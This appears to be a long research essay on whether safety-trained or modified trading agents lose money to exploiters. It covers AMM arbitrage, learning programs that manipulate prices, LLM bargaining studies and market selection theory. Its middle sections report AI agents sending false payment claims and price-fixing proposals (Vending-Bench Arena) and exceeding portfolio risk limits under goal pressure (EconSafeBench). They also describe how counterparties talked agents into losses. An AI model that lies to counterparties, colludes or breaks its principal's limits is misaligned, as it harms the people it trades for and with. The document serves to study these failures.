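A fall in price costs the same amount. The average value of r² is the variance of the price, so the pool loses one eighth of the variance per unit of its value. If the token's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily price changes) is 5%, the loss is

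0.05² ÷ 8 = 0.03125% a day

or about 11% a year. Doubling the volatility would quadruple the loss. The result assumes that arbitrageurs trade continuously and pay no fees.

Competition between arbitrageurs doesn't return this money to the pool. Competition protected Laibson's consumer because traders had to make better offers, but a pool's formula gives everyone the same price, so arbitrageurs compete to trade first. Fritsch and Canidio (2024) note in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity* that most of the profit therefore goes to the validators who decide the order of transactions. An agent that posts fixed prices could have the same problem, because exploiters would spend their gains on trading first instead of offering it better terms.

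*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that 19 major arbitrageurs extracted $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between ordinary exchanges and pools on the Ethereum blockchain, or about $32 per trade. Three of the arbitrageurs took roughly three quarters of the total.

### How far fees offset the loss

Pools charge a fee on every trade, which brings in money from ordinary customers and gives the pool a small no-trade range. With a 0.3% fee, an arbitrageur can't profit until the pool's price is wrong by more than 0.3%. *From Impermanent Loss to Sustainable Gain* (2026) describes a small test of this on a real blockchain, with two $3,000 pools that only an arbitrage program could use. Removing the fee made arbitrage more frequent and potentially more profitable.

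Whether fees cover the whole loss depends on the pool. Milionis and colleagues studied a large constant-product pool of ether and dollar-backed tokens on the exchange Uniswap from August 2021 to July 2022. The pool's fees exceeded its arbitrage losses by about 8% of its value a year. Its providers still lost about 6% a year because the pool held ether while the price of ether was falling, a loss they would have suffered even without arbitrage.

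Fritsch and Canidio examined more Uniswap pools, over 2022 and 2023. They compared actual fees with the losses from simulated arbitrage against prices on the exchange Binance. In most of the largest Uniswap version 3 pools, fees were lower than arbitrage losses, and in one of the busiest they covered only about 80% of losses. Some pools for less popular tokens did better, with fees about 50% above losses in two cases. In version 2 pools, fees were about three times the losses during the second year. *The Price of Liquidity* (2025) found that fees and losses were nearly equal in a constant-product pool, with losses over 30-day periods averaging about 97% of fees.

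Version 3 lets providers choose the range of prices at which their money is available, and change that range when the market moves. Fritsch and Canidio suggested that active providers might be taking fees that would otherwise go to passive ones. In *Not All LPs Are Equal*, Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for a gap between the two groups with data from February to November 2025. They counted a provider as active if it added and withdrew money within 20 seconds. Passive providers tended to do worse than the pool as a whole where providers could choose a price range, but there was almost no difference in version 2, where they can't.

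A passive liquidity provider that follows a fixed rule can lose in two ways. Arbitrageurs take money from it directly, and faster providers can collect the fees that would have covered those losses. A cautious trading agent that leaves its quotes unchanged could likewise lose its best customers to competitors, even if nobody deliberately exploits it.

### Pools that can change their prices without a trade

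More frequent trading reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Ethereum processes a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and Fritsch and Canidio estimated that cutting the interval to a tenth of a second would reduce arbitrage losses by 20% to 70%, depending on the currencies. A more direct solution is to let somebody correct the pool's price before an arbitrageur does.

Proprietary automated market makers, which appeared in 2024, work this way. A single operator supplies the money and updates the prices without having to trade. One such program, Tessera, calculates all its quotes from one stored price and one spread, so a single cheap message can move them all. Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis (2026), in *Active Liquidity On Chain*, compared these programs with ordinary pools over a year ending in August 2026. They valued each trade at the market price two seconds later, which gives the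 following average results for each $1 million traded:

| Blockchain | Ordinary pools | Pools with an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Solana | −$22 | +$37 |
| Base | −$62 | +$119 |
| Monad | −$206 | +$169 |

Ordinary pools also lost customers. By 2026, the new programs handled more than half of the trading between Solana's own currency and the main dollar-backed token on that blockchain.

Better prices explain only part of the difference. Solmaz and colleagues found that the operators also charge more to customers who seem likely to be arbitrageurs, and sometimes fill trades at worse prices than they quoted, which the researchers call spoofing. The gap in the table therefore overstates what an honest operator would gain just by updating its prices.

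The improvement also reduces transparency. Anyone can read the code of a version 2 pool, and not even its creator can change it, so anyone can work out exactly how the pool will trade. The new programs' pricing logic is secret, and Solmaz and colleagues had to decode it. It would be hard to keep a safety rule secret in this way if regulators needed to inspect it.

### Programs that learn to manipulate

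Larsen and Veiby discovered Timber Hill's weakness by watching its prices. Recent simulations test whether a learning program could find such a weakness by trial and error. It might if one large trade moves the price less than several small trades of the same total size.

Suppose the price moves with the square root of the trade's size, so that a trade of one share moves it by $1 and a trade of four shares moves it by only $2. A trader buys four shares one at a time, which raises the price from $100 to $104, and then sells all four together, which lowers it to $102. If each trade takes place halfway between the old price and the new one, the shares cost $408 and sell for $412. The trader makes $4 and ends with no shares. If the price moved in proportion to the size of each trade, selling the four shares together would bring it back to $100, and the trader would break even. Timber Hill's program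 was an extreme case, since even a tiny purchase moved its price.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, put a learning program in a simulated market of this kind without telling it how prices responded to trades. The program had to start and finish with no shares. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy steadily and then sell everything at the end, which made a reliable profit when random price movements were small or moderate. A conventional method that knew the correct form of the price equation, but had to estimate the numbers in it from the same amount of data, lost money on average. With ten times as much data, the conventional method beat the learning program only when random movements were small.

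Neither method made a reliable profit when random movements were large. Tsaknaki and colleagues based this high setting on the volatility of Microsoft shares, and the moderate setting was less than a fifth as high. The experiment therefore gives limited evidence about widely traded shares, though it is more relevant to a thin market where one agent's quotes largely determine the price. The reward formula also helped the program find its strategy. The researchers note that the formula favoured buying at each step, and when they reversed the relevant sign, the program sold first instead.

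*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) adds simulated traders who follow the crowd. A single learning program among them produced repeated cycles of manipulation, and these cycles depended on prices responding to the square root of trade size. The result suggests that a market maker could prevent this kind of attack by changing how its prices respond to trades, without identifying the attacker.

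A learning program can also profit outside the market it manipulates. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe work by Shearer and others in which a learning program manipulated a financial benchmark, a published figure that determines payments under other contracts. If a safety rule makes an AI agent sell when a benchmark falls, an exploiter could use the same method to force a sale.

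## Language-model agents that buy, sell and negotiate

The Norwegian day traders had to infer Timber Hill's rule from its prices, but a customer of a language-model agent can ask it for a discount. Developers train these models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Some of that training is a safety modification because it limits what a model will do for profit, and it might make the model too accommodating to the people it trades with. But a language model can also lose money because it bargains badly or values goods inconsistently. The unmodified benchmark may well have both faults, so a loss counts as a cost of safety only if the safety modification caused it.

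### Anthropic's office shop

In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, looked for suppliers online and talked to customers over the office chat. Its instructions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

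Anthropic's AI agent Claudius lost money. According to the news site The Decoder, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes "for pennies on the dollar". Buyers could resell metal bought that cheaply, so this was close to two-sided arbitrage. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", but thought that a better set-up and more intelligent models would fix most of the problems.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent software for keeping track of customers, and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But people could still manipulate the agents. Some employees tried to buy gold bars below their market value, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the system in their newsroom found ways to get items for free.

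Anthropic suspected that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions as a friend would. This is plausible, since the model may treat a customer's message much like a request from a user it is supposed to help. But the project can't confirm it. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the number of shops between the two phases, so nobody can tell how much each change affected the results. The newer models had also been trained to be helpful, and they made a profit. To measure how that training affects profit, Anthropic would have had to run the same shop with a version of Claude trained without it.

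### Weaker models get worse prices

There is better evidence that weak bargaining skill costs money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price.

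One comparison used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. When a weak model bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from a copy of itself. When a weak model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it received 7% to 14% less. The effect on profit is larger than these differences in price. If an item costs a seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price reduces the profit from $20 to $6.

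Differences in training probably don't explain the whole gap. Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of the same instruction-trained Qwen model, and the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

Some losses came from failures to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Several models paid more than the retail price when they had a large budget. Typically, the seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer answered despite instructions not to reveal its budget unless necessary, and the seller raised its price to match. Honesty may explain these disclosures, but safety training doesn't always lead to overpaying. OpenAI had also given GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini safety training, and they never overpaid in this way.

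All nine models are now old, but a later experiment with real goods gave a similar result. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of the company's employees in four parallel markets. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

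The 69 participants' agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. On average, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item than those with weaker agents, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average deal's value of about $22. People with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage, which would make it easier for an exploiter to repeat the trade.

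General ability doesn't always predict bargaining results. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), six models traded an item worth 40 units to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and each model played 120 games in each role. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both, although its scores on general benchmarks are close to GPT-4.1's.

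Even a strong model can bargain poorly without being exploited. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 160 negotiations over price and other terms, such as delivery times and return policies. Agreements were scored mainly on the total value they created for both sides. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100, and the average score fell by 5.7 points when there were several buyers or sellers. Much of the missing value went to neither party.

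### Information that helps the other side

An ordinary bargainer does better after learning what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether this holds for language models. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, including its price, colour, warranty and seven other terms. In some of the trials, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. They scored each side's result from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal:

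| Who had the list | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained and the seller lost. The seller's written reasoning showed that the seller understood what the buyer wanted but used this knowledge to make concessions without asking for much in return. For example, sellers that gave up their preferred model of car or interior got almost the same price as sellers that didn't. Requiring both agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer didn't help. Among agents that both had the list, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

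Helpfulness training might explain the sellers' behaviour if it taught the model to please customers in particular. A general tendency to please would presumably have weakened the model as a buyer too, but in that role it was much less accommodating and tended to resist what it inferred the seller wanted. This experiment can't distinguish a tendency to please customers from a lack of bargaining skill.

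The first number mentioned also had a large influence on the result of the negotiations, an effect called anchoring. In the car sales, the opening price predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did. Ríos and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models that played 100 games against copies of themselves. The correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

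An exploiter could try to profit from this by opening with an extreme price. Neither study shows how much that would earn, because the models chose their own opening prices, and a seller who opens high may also be one who would have held out for more anyway. To measure the effect, experimenters would need to set the opening price themselves.

### Dutch books from separate conversations

Language models can also lose money without any bargaining if their probabilities are inconsistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events and checked whether the models' probabilities followed three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

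In one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 American presidential election. In another, it gave a 55% chance that somebody who isn't a Democrat would win. Suppose an exploiter sells an agent a $100 contract on each outcome at those prices:

| Winner | Agent pays | Agent receives | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat | $50 + $55 = $105 | $100 | −$5 |
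| Anybody else | $50 + $55 = $105 | $100 | −$5 |

The model gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. At those prices, a pair of contracts that each paid $100, one on each outcome, would cost $123 and return $100 whatever happened. This is a Dutch book, and some of the others would cost more.

The model also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. An exploiter could sell the agent the second contract for $80 and buy the first from it for $60. If Russia held at least 75%, both contracts would pay and cancel out. If it held less than 70%, neither would pay. The exploiter would keep $20 in both cases, and would make $120 if Russia's share fell between 70% and 75%.

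When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for the newer open model Gemma 4. The models can evidently apply the rules when the chat includes their earlier answers. An exploiter can therefore make one trade in one chat and the matching trade in another, just as it could with an agent that forgets which options it has turned down.

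These rates show how often the models were inconsistent, but not by how much. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a violation and ran the models with some randomness, so the same question could get two different answers. One of their pairs asked about courts "blocking" and "striking down" a rule, which aren't quite the same event. The models stated probabilities but never had to bet on them. An agent that bought contracts only at five points below its stated probability would pay $95 for the two election contracts and be safe, but it would still pay $113 for the two on Taiwan.

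These results give no evidence that safety training is the cause. The missing record of earlier answers is a simpler explanation, and a model without safety training would lack that record too.

### False claims in a simulated vending business

Counterparties can also take money by lying. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, August 2026) examines how often language models do this when they run competing businesses. The paper uses Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which typically four agents run vending machines at the same location for a year. Each agent starts with $500, buys its own stock, and can email its competitors and trade with them. Its instructions tell it to run the business profitably and don't mention deception or collusion.

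The researchers analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They classed an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, a threat, manipulation, or a proposal to fix prices or divide up the market. By this definition, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every simulation contained some. In one simulation, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to agree to a price of $3.00 for water.

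About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, such as that a payment had been made. Many of these claims may have been mistakes. The agents' reasoning was available in 218 cases, and it confirmed a misaligned intention in only 33 of them, and never for a false claim. But the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they could have missed some lies.

All 137 false claims about payments concerned facts the agent could look up in its bank records, and in 73% of cases it had read the records within the previous day. This suggests inconsistent judgement more than a lack of information. A competitor that sends goods because it believes a false claim of payment loses them whatever the reason for the claim.

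Li and colleagues then tested whether stronger models take advantage of weaker ones. They ranked 12 of the models by how much profit each made running a vending business alone. A sender's advantage in rank had almost no effect on the odds that its email was misaligned (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no effect). Stronger models weren't more misaligned overall either. Judgments of the emails by two other AI models also showed no clear effect, but the margins of error were wide enough to include a halving or doubling of the odds.

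This is consistent with the finding that weaker agents get worse prices, because Li and colleagues measured who sent misaligned emails to whom, not who lost money. A strong model can take most of the gain from a trade by bargaining honestly. Competition reduced the models' average profit from $3,076 to $1,447, and the strongest models lost the most, but the researchers don't attribute the fall to misaligned emails.

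Li and colleagues describe Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) as the closest earlier work. In this simulation, assistant agents buy from service agents, and the researchers score the transactions for welfare, manipulation and bias. Each transaction is separate, so the simulation can't show what happens when agents deal with the same competitors for a year. Past dealings mattered in Vending-Bench Arena, where an agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back.

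### Fraudulent sellers and price wars

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) compared the same models with and without a protective instruction. In one simulation, 12 agents bought used cars from 12 sellers, some of which were false identities run by a single fraudster. The fraudster sold only poor cars, each worth $5,000 to a buyer, and advertised them as better. A car in good condition normally cost at least $27,500, so a buyer who believed the advertisement could lose $22,500. Buyers rated the sellers, but when an identity's rating fell below 30%, the fraudster replaced it with a new one that started at 80%.

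With three fraudulent sellers, the fraudster took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Karten and colleagues then told Gemini buyers that some sellers lie, gave them the normal price range for each level of quality, and had them review their past purchases. With six fraudulent sellers, these changes reduced the fraudster's share by about 30% without much effect on the amount of trade. On average, the buyers went from losing heavily to almost breaking even.

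Training a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to avoid fraud raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%. But the trained buyer accepted only 17% to 33% of honest sellers' offers, so it may have missed some good purchases.

The second simulation was a price war between five firms that sold the same product for a year. Each unit cost a firm $1, and each customer bought from the cheapest of the firms it could see. When each customer could see three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt. No firm run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, although all three models had the same instructions.

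The researchers then told some of the firms never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. A competitor that knows about this fixed limit can undercut the firm without retaliation. The instruction worked well only when enough firms followed it. When three of the five firms had it, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT firms still went bankrupt. When all five had it, the rate for Gemini fell to 7%. But if customers could compare all five prices, at least 65% of firms failed even when all five had the instruction, whichever model ran them.

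Those rates cover all the firms together, so they don't show whether a firm with the instruction did worse than one without it. The results were clearer when Karten and colleagues trained the small Qwen model to keep prices stable. Between 84% and 99% of the trained firms survived, and the survival rate of the untrained firms that competed with them rose from zero to 68%.

### Limits that give way under pressure

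An exploiter can profit from a safety rule only if the agent follows it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a test of whether models keep to such rules when money is at stake. Its 828 cases cover tasks such as managing a portfolio, quoting prices and setting wages. In each case a rule conflicts with the agent's goal, and the pressure to break it comes from the user, from someone else such as a manager or counterparty, or only from the goal itself.

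All eight models broke rules, at rates from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. One rule limited how much of a risky asset a portfolio agent could hold. Every model refused every time the user openly asked it to exceed the limit, but two of the models exceeded it in 92% and 94% of cases when the agent instead had a target for its returns.

An exploiter who expected such an agent to stop buying at its limit would therefore often be wrong. The agent is harder to predict, but its principal loses the protection the limit was supposed to provide. Some agents obeyed the rules at first but began to break them over 30 periods as their targets rose, so a short test could miss the problem.

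Counterparties may also be able to talk an agent out of its rules. Five of the eight models broke rules clearly more often when another person pressed them to than when they had only a goal. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 29.5% to 48.1%, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke rules slightly less often under the same pressure. An exploiter facing a model like Qwen2.5-7B may do better by arguing with it than by trading against its limits.

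### An experiment that would isolate safety training

None of these studies compares the same model with and without safety training in bargaining or repeated games. Ouyang and colleagues linked such training to greater risk aversion but didn't measure losses to a counterparty. Agent Bazaar comes closer, but its instructions were meant to improve the agents' results as well as protect the market, whereas a safety modification might worsen those results.

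A cleaner experiment would start with one base model and train two copies of it on the same examples of bargaining and following instructions. Only one copy would also get safety training. The researchers would first check that this training made the copy safer, since otherwise there is no safety gain to weigh against any trading losses. Both copies would then trade the same goods, with the same reservation prices, against the same counterparties. Some counterparties should be programs that learn to exploit whichever copy they face, because a weakness of the kind Casper described may not appear in ordinary trading.

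The results could separate the three causes as follows:

| Possible cause | What the researchers would see |
|---|---|
| Safety training | The safety-trained copy loses more than the other, and counterparties gain the difference |
| Weak bargaining skill | Both copies lose similar amounts to a stronger model |
| Inconsistent judgement | Both copies give the same item different values in separate chats |

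Safety training might also make the model a worse bargainer in general. To test for this, counterparties could make each offer twice, once as bare numbers and once with a friendly appeal for help. If the safety-trained copy gives way only to the appeals, the cause is probably a tendency to please. If it does equally badly with bare numbers, it has probably lost some bargaining skill. The experimenters should also randomize opening prices so that anchoring affects both copies equally.

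Training a third copy to help its principal but not its counterparties would test Anthropic's explanation of what went wrong in its shop. If that copy were as safe as the second and lost no more money than the first, developers could avoid the extra losses by changing whom the model tries to help.

If prices for the same item typically vary by about 10% and safety training changes them by 2%, the experiment would need roughly 400 negotiations with each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Project Deal, with 186 deals in total, was too small to find an effect of that size.

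## How quickly losses accumulate in a market

Milton Friedman and other economists argued in the 1950s and 1960s that everyone with bad judgement loses money in markets, and that prices therefore come to reflect good judgement. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this idea the market selection hypothesis. It holds only under certain conditions. When it does, any safety modification that distorts an agent's prices will eventually empty its account, though the losses can take anywhere from one bet to thousands to accumulate.

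### Acting on 90% when the truth is 80%

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates the process with investors who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. Suppose the event happens in 80% of rounds. One contract pays $1 if it happens and another pays $1 if it doesn't. An investor who wants the fastest long-run growth should follow the Kelly rule, which splits their money between the contracts in proportion to the probabilities. An investor who has the correct probability therefore puts 80% on the event, while a modified agent that has the same aim but acts on a probability of 90% puts 90% on it.

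When the event happens, the agent's wealth relative to the correct investor's is multiplied by 90/80, or 1.125. When it doesn't happen, the multiplier is 10/20, or 0.5. In ten typical rounds the event happens eight times, which leaves the agent with

1.125⁸ × 0.5² = 0.64

of its original relative wealth. That is a fall of about 4.3% a round, so the agent's relative wealth halves in about 16 rounds. An agent that bets every trading day would get there in just over three weeks.

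The average fall in the logarithm of relative wealth is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

This quantity is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the agent's. It rises steeply with the size of the error:

| Probability the agent acts on | Typical fall in relative wealth per round | Rounds until relative wealth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.03% | About 2,160 |
| 85% | 0.9% | 77 |
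| 90% | 4.3% | 16 |
| 95% | 13% | 5 |
| 100% | None until the event fails to happen, then everything | Ruined after five rounds on average |

If the true chance of a crash were 10% but an agent with utility indifference bet as if it were 2.4%, the agent would lose half its relative wealth in about ten rounds.

Short records can be very misleading. The event has an 11% chance of happening ten times in a row. If it does, the agent that acts on 90% will have 3.2 times its original relative wealth, and the agent that acts on 100% will have 9.3 times. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which successful bold bets make some investors extremely rich for a while. It concludes that such a market fails to reveal the true probabilities, because prices depend on how much money backs each belief.

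The typical fall in wealth also differs from the average loss. If correct investors own almost all the money, a $1 contract on the event costs about 80 cents, which is a fair price. The agent then loses nothing on average, but only because increasingly rare lucky streaks offset the usual outcome, in which it goes broke. It starts to lose on average once its money moves the price. In Blume and Easley's example, the price is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If the agent and a correct investor each own half the money, the contract costs 85 cents, and the agent loses an average of 2% of its wealth in that round.

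### Patience and the survival index

An investor's patience matters as well as their accuracy. Economists measure it with a discount factor, β, which is the value an investor places today on one unit of consumption in the next period. In the betting example, each investor spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every round and invests the rest. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

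survival index = ln β − relative entropy

An investor whose index is lower than someone else's eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) studied an economy in which people trade shares in assets with uncertain output. He found that if some investors predict correctly, any equally patient investor who survives must also predict correctly. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended this result to all complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event. Their theorem also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds. Under these conditions, an investor's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether they survive. The simple form of the index applies when each round's outcome is independent of earlier ones and investors'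 beliefs don't change.

Enough patience can outweigh a wrong belief. Suppose the investor with the correct belief has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of −0.051. If the agent that acts on 90% has a discount factor of 0.995, its index is higher, at −0.049. The agent eventually owns everything, and the price settles at 90 cents, which is wrong. Its principal may not benefit much, because the agent builds its wealth by postponing spending.

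Impatience reduces an agent's relative wealth much faster. An agent that halves the value of money for each round of delay has a discount factor of 0.5. Even with perfect forecasts, its wealth falls by 47% a round relative to that of an investor with a factor of 0.95. The agent loses this wealth by choosing to spend early, not because anyone cheats it. A principal who wanted the money early loses nothing, but one who was saving for a pension may be left with very little.

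Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, reached a similar conclusion about households that own a country's capital and can't borrow against future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. If the most patient household has an annual discount factor of 0.95, it saves until the return on capital falls to about 5.3%. A household with a factor of 0.9 would need a return of about 11% to keep its capital, so it gradually spends it. (Later economists found that some paths of this economy never settle into the steady state.)

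### Agents that keep learning

An agent that learns from results may lose much more slowly than one with a fixed error. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares no-regret algorithms with Bayesian learners, which start with a set of possible models and shift weight towards those that predict well. It defines regret as the shortfall in the logarithm of wealth relative to the best fixed rule. An agent survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant.

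Standard no-regret algorithms fail this test against a Bayesian whose finite set of models includes the true one, because their regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds while the Bayesian's expected regret stays constant. But their relative wealth declines gradually. If the gap in regret equals the logarithm of the number of rounds, an agent takes 1,000 rounds to fall to a thousandth of its original relative wealth, compared with about 156 rounds for the agent that always acts on 90%.

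If none of a Bayesian learner's models is correct, a no-regret algorithm almost surely drives the learner out of the market, however small the error. Removing the true model from such an agent's beliefs for safety therefore causes losses that the agent can't learn to avoid.

### When wrong beliefs survive

Selection can fail when nobody can bet against a mistake. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, two investors buy the same asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other thinks it triples. The optimist saves more to buy more of it, and after ten periods the correct investor's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to under 2%. A contract that let the correct investor bet against the tripling could prevent this, but the example has no such contract. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the numbers, but the problem is realistic for modified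 agents, since few people are likely to trade contracts on when a particular AI will be shut down. Exploiters would have to use related contracts, such as crash insurance.

Optimists can also do well in a growing economy. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) models investors who spend nothing until a final date. Investors who are more cautious than the Kelly rule hold too few shares to grow their wealth at the fastest rate. Moderate optimism makes them buy more, so an optimist can outgrow an equally cautious investor with correct beliefs. With a relative risk aversion of 2 (the Kelly rule corresponds to 1) and annual volatility of 15%, the optimist wins even when overestimating growth by up to 4.5 percentage points a year. A pessimist always loses out, so this exception does not help an agent whose safety modification makes it pessimistic.

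The result also depends on investors not spending along the way. In *Market Selection* (2009), Kogan, Ross and colleagues allowed continuous spending and found that market selection works if either total resources or relative risk aversion stays within bounds. They concluded that economists can't extend the hypothesis much further.

An investor who has lost nearly everything may still affect prices. In an example from Kogan and colleagues, a trader with almost no money halves the price of a share relative to a safe bond. The trader buys claims to most of what the economy would produce in the worst outcomes. These claims cost little because there would be so little output, but they leave everyone else very short in those outcomes. A bond that still pays in those outcomes therefore becomes much more valuable than a share that pays almost nothing in them. An agent that assumes the worst might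 buy similar protection, and so keep crash insurance expensive long after losing most of its wealth.

### Earning more by creating risk

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that mistaken investors can even earn higher average returns than correct ones. In the paper's model, two assets pay identical fixed dividends, but the price of one moves with the changing opinions of noise traders, who treat worthless information as if it were useful. Better-informed investors must sell after one period, when noise traders may have become more pessimistic, so they demand compensation for the risk of holding the volatile asset. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of that asset and so collect more of the compensation for a risk they created themselves. If they are too optimistic, they push the price so high that the advantage disappears.

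De Long and colleagues acknowledged that higher average returns don't guarantee survival, because a trader can have high average wealth and still be almost certain to end up poor. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, they argued that noise traders could even come to dominate a market if they didn't affect its prices. Blume and Easley (2007) objected in *Market Competition and Selection* that traders who dominated a market would affect its prices, and that better-informed investors could then profit from those traders' mistakes.

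### Cautious investors

An agent that assumes the worst can survive by refusing to bet. Suppose it thinks the chance of the event lies between 60% and 90%. If it starts with safe wealth and the contract costs 80 cents, it won't trade, because the price falls within that range. Blume and Easley describe work by Condie (2008), who found that such investors have no effect on prices but can survive alongside investors with correct beliefs if the economy's total output is certain.

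If total output is uncertain, somebody has to bear that risk. An agent that refuses to bear any of it misses the reward, so its wealth grows more slowly than that of investors who accept the risk. If the agent holds assets that pay when the event happens, it acts as if the event's probability were only 60%. Its relative wealth then falls by 8.7% a round and halves in about eight rounds. Condie showed that a worst-case investor can't survive in such an economy against an investor with correct beliefs if the true probability is well inside the worst-case investor's range.

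Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015), in *Survival with ambiguity*, reached a different conclusion for investors who give unfavourable probabilities extra weight instead of considering only the worst one. Some of these investors survive, and they drive out investors with correct beliefs when total output is uncertain. For this to happen, their dislike of unknown odds must fall as they get richer, and their caution must affect their planning strongly enough. In an earlier version, Guerdjikova and Sciubba explain that unknown odds can make such investors behave as if they were more patient, which can offset the losses from their distorted beliefs. Of two agents that look equally cautious, one may therefore survive in the long run while the other does not.

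### Why exploiters may fail to collect

As in the example of the German bond futures, an exploiter can run out of money before a wrong price is corrected, so it may have to trade on a small scale. Suppose modified agents have pushed a $100 share up to $110. An exploiter with $1 million borrows and sells $5 million of these shares, expecting to make about $455,000 when the price falls back. If the price first rises to $132, the exploiter loses its entire $1 million and has to close the position. Selling only $1 million of shares would be safer, but would make only about $91,000 if the price fell back to $100.

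In 1997, Shleifer and Vishny described how traders who exploit mispricing can run out of capital when prices move against them. This happened to Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, in 1998. Even exploiters with enough money may not wait for prices to correct, because clients often judge fund managers on short-term results. De Long and colleagues cite a study by Figlewski in which mistaken traders could take a very long time to lose most of their money, because the people betting against them took only small positions.

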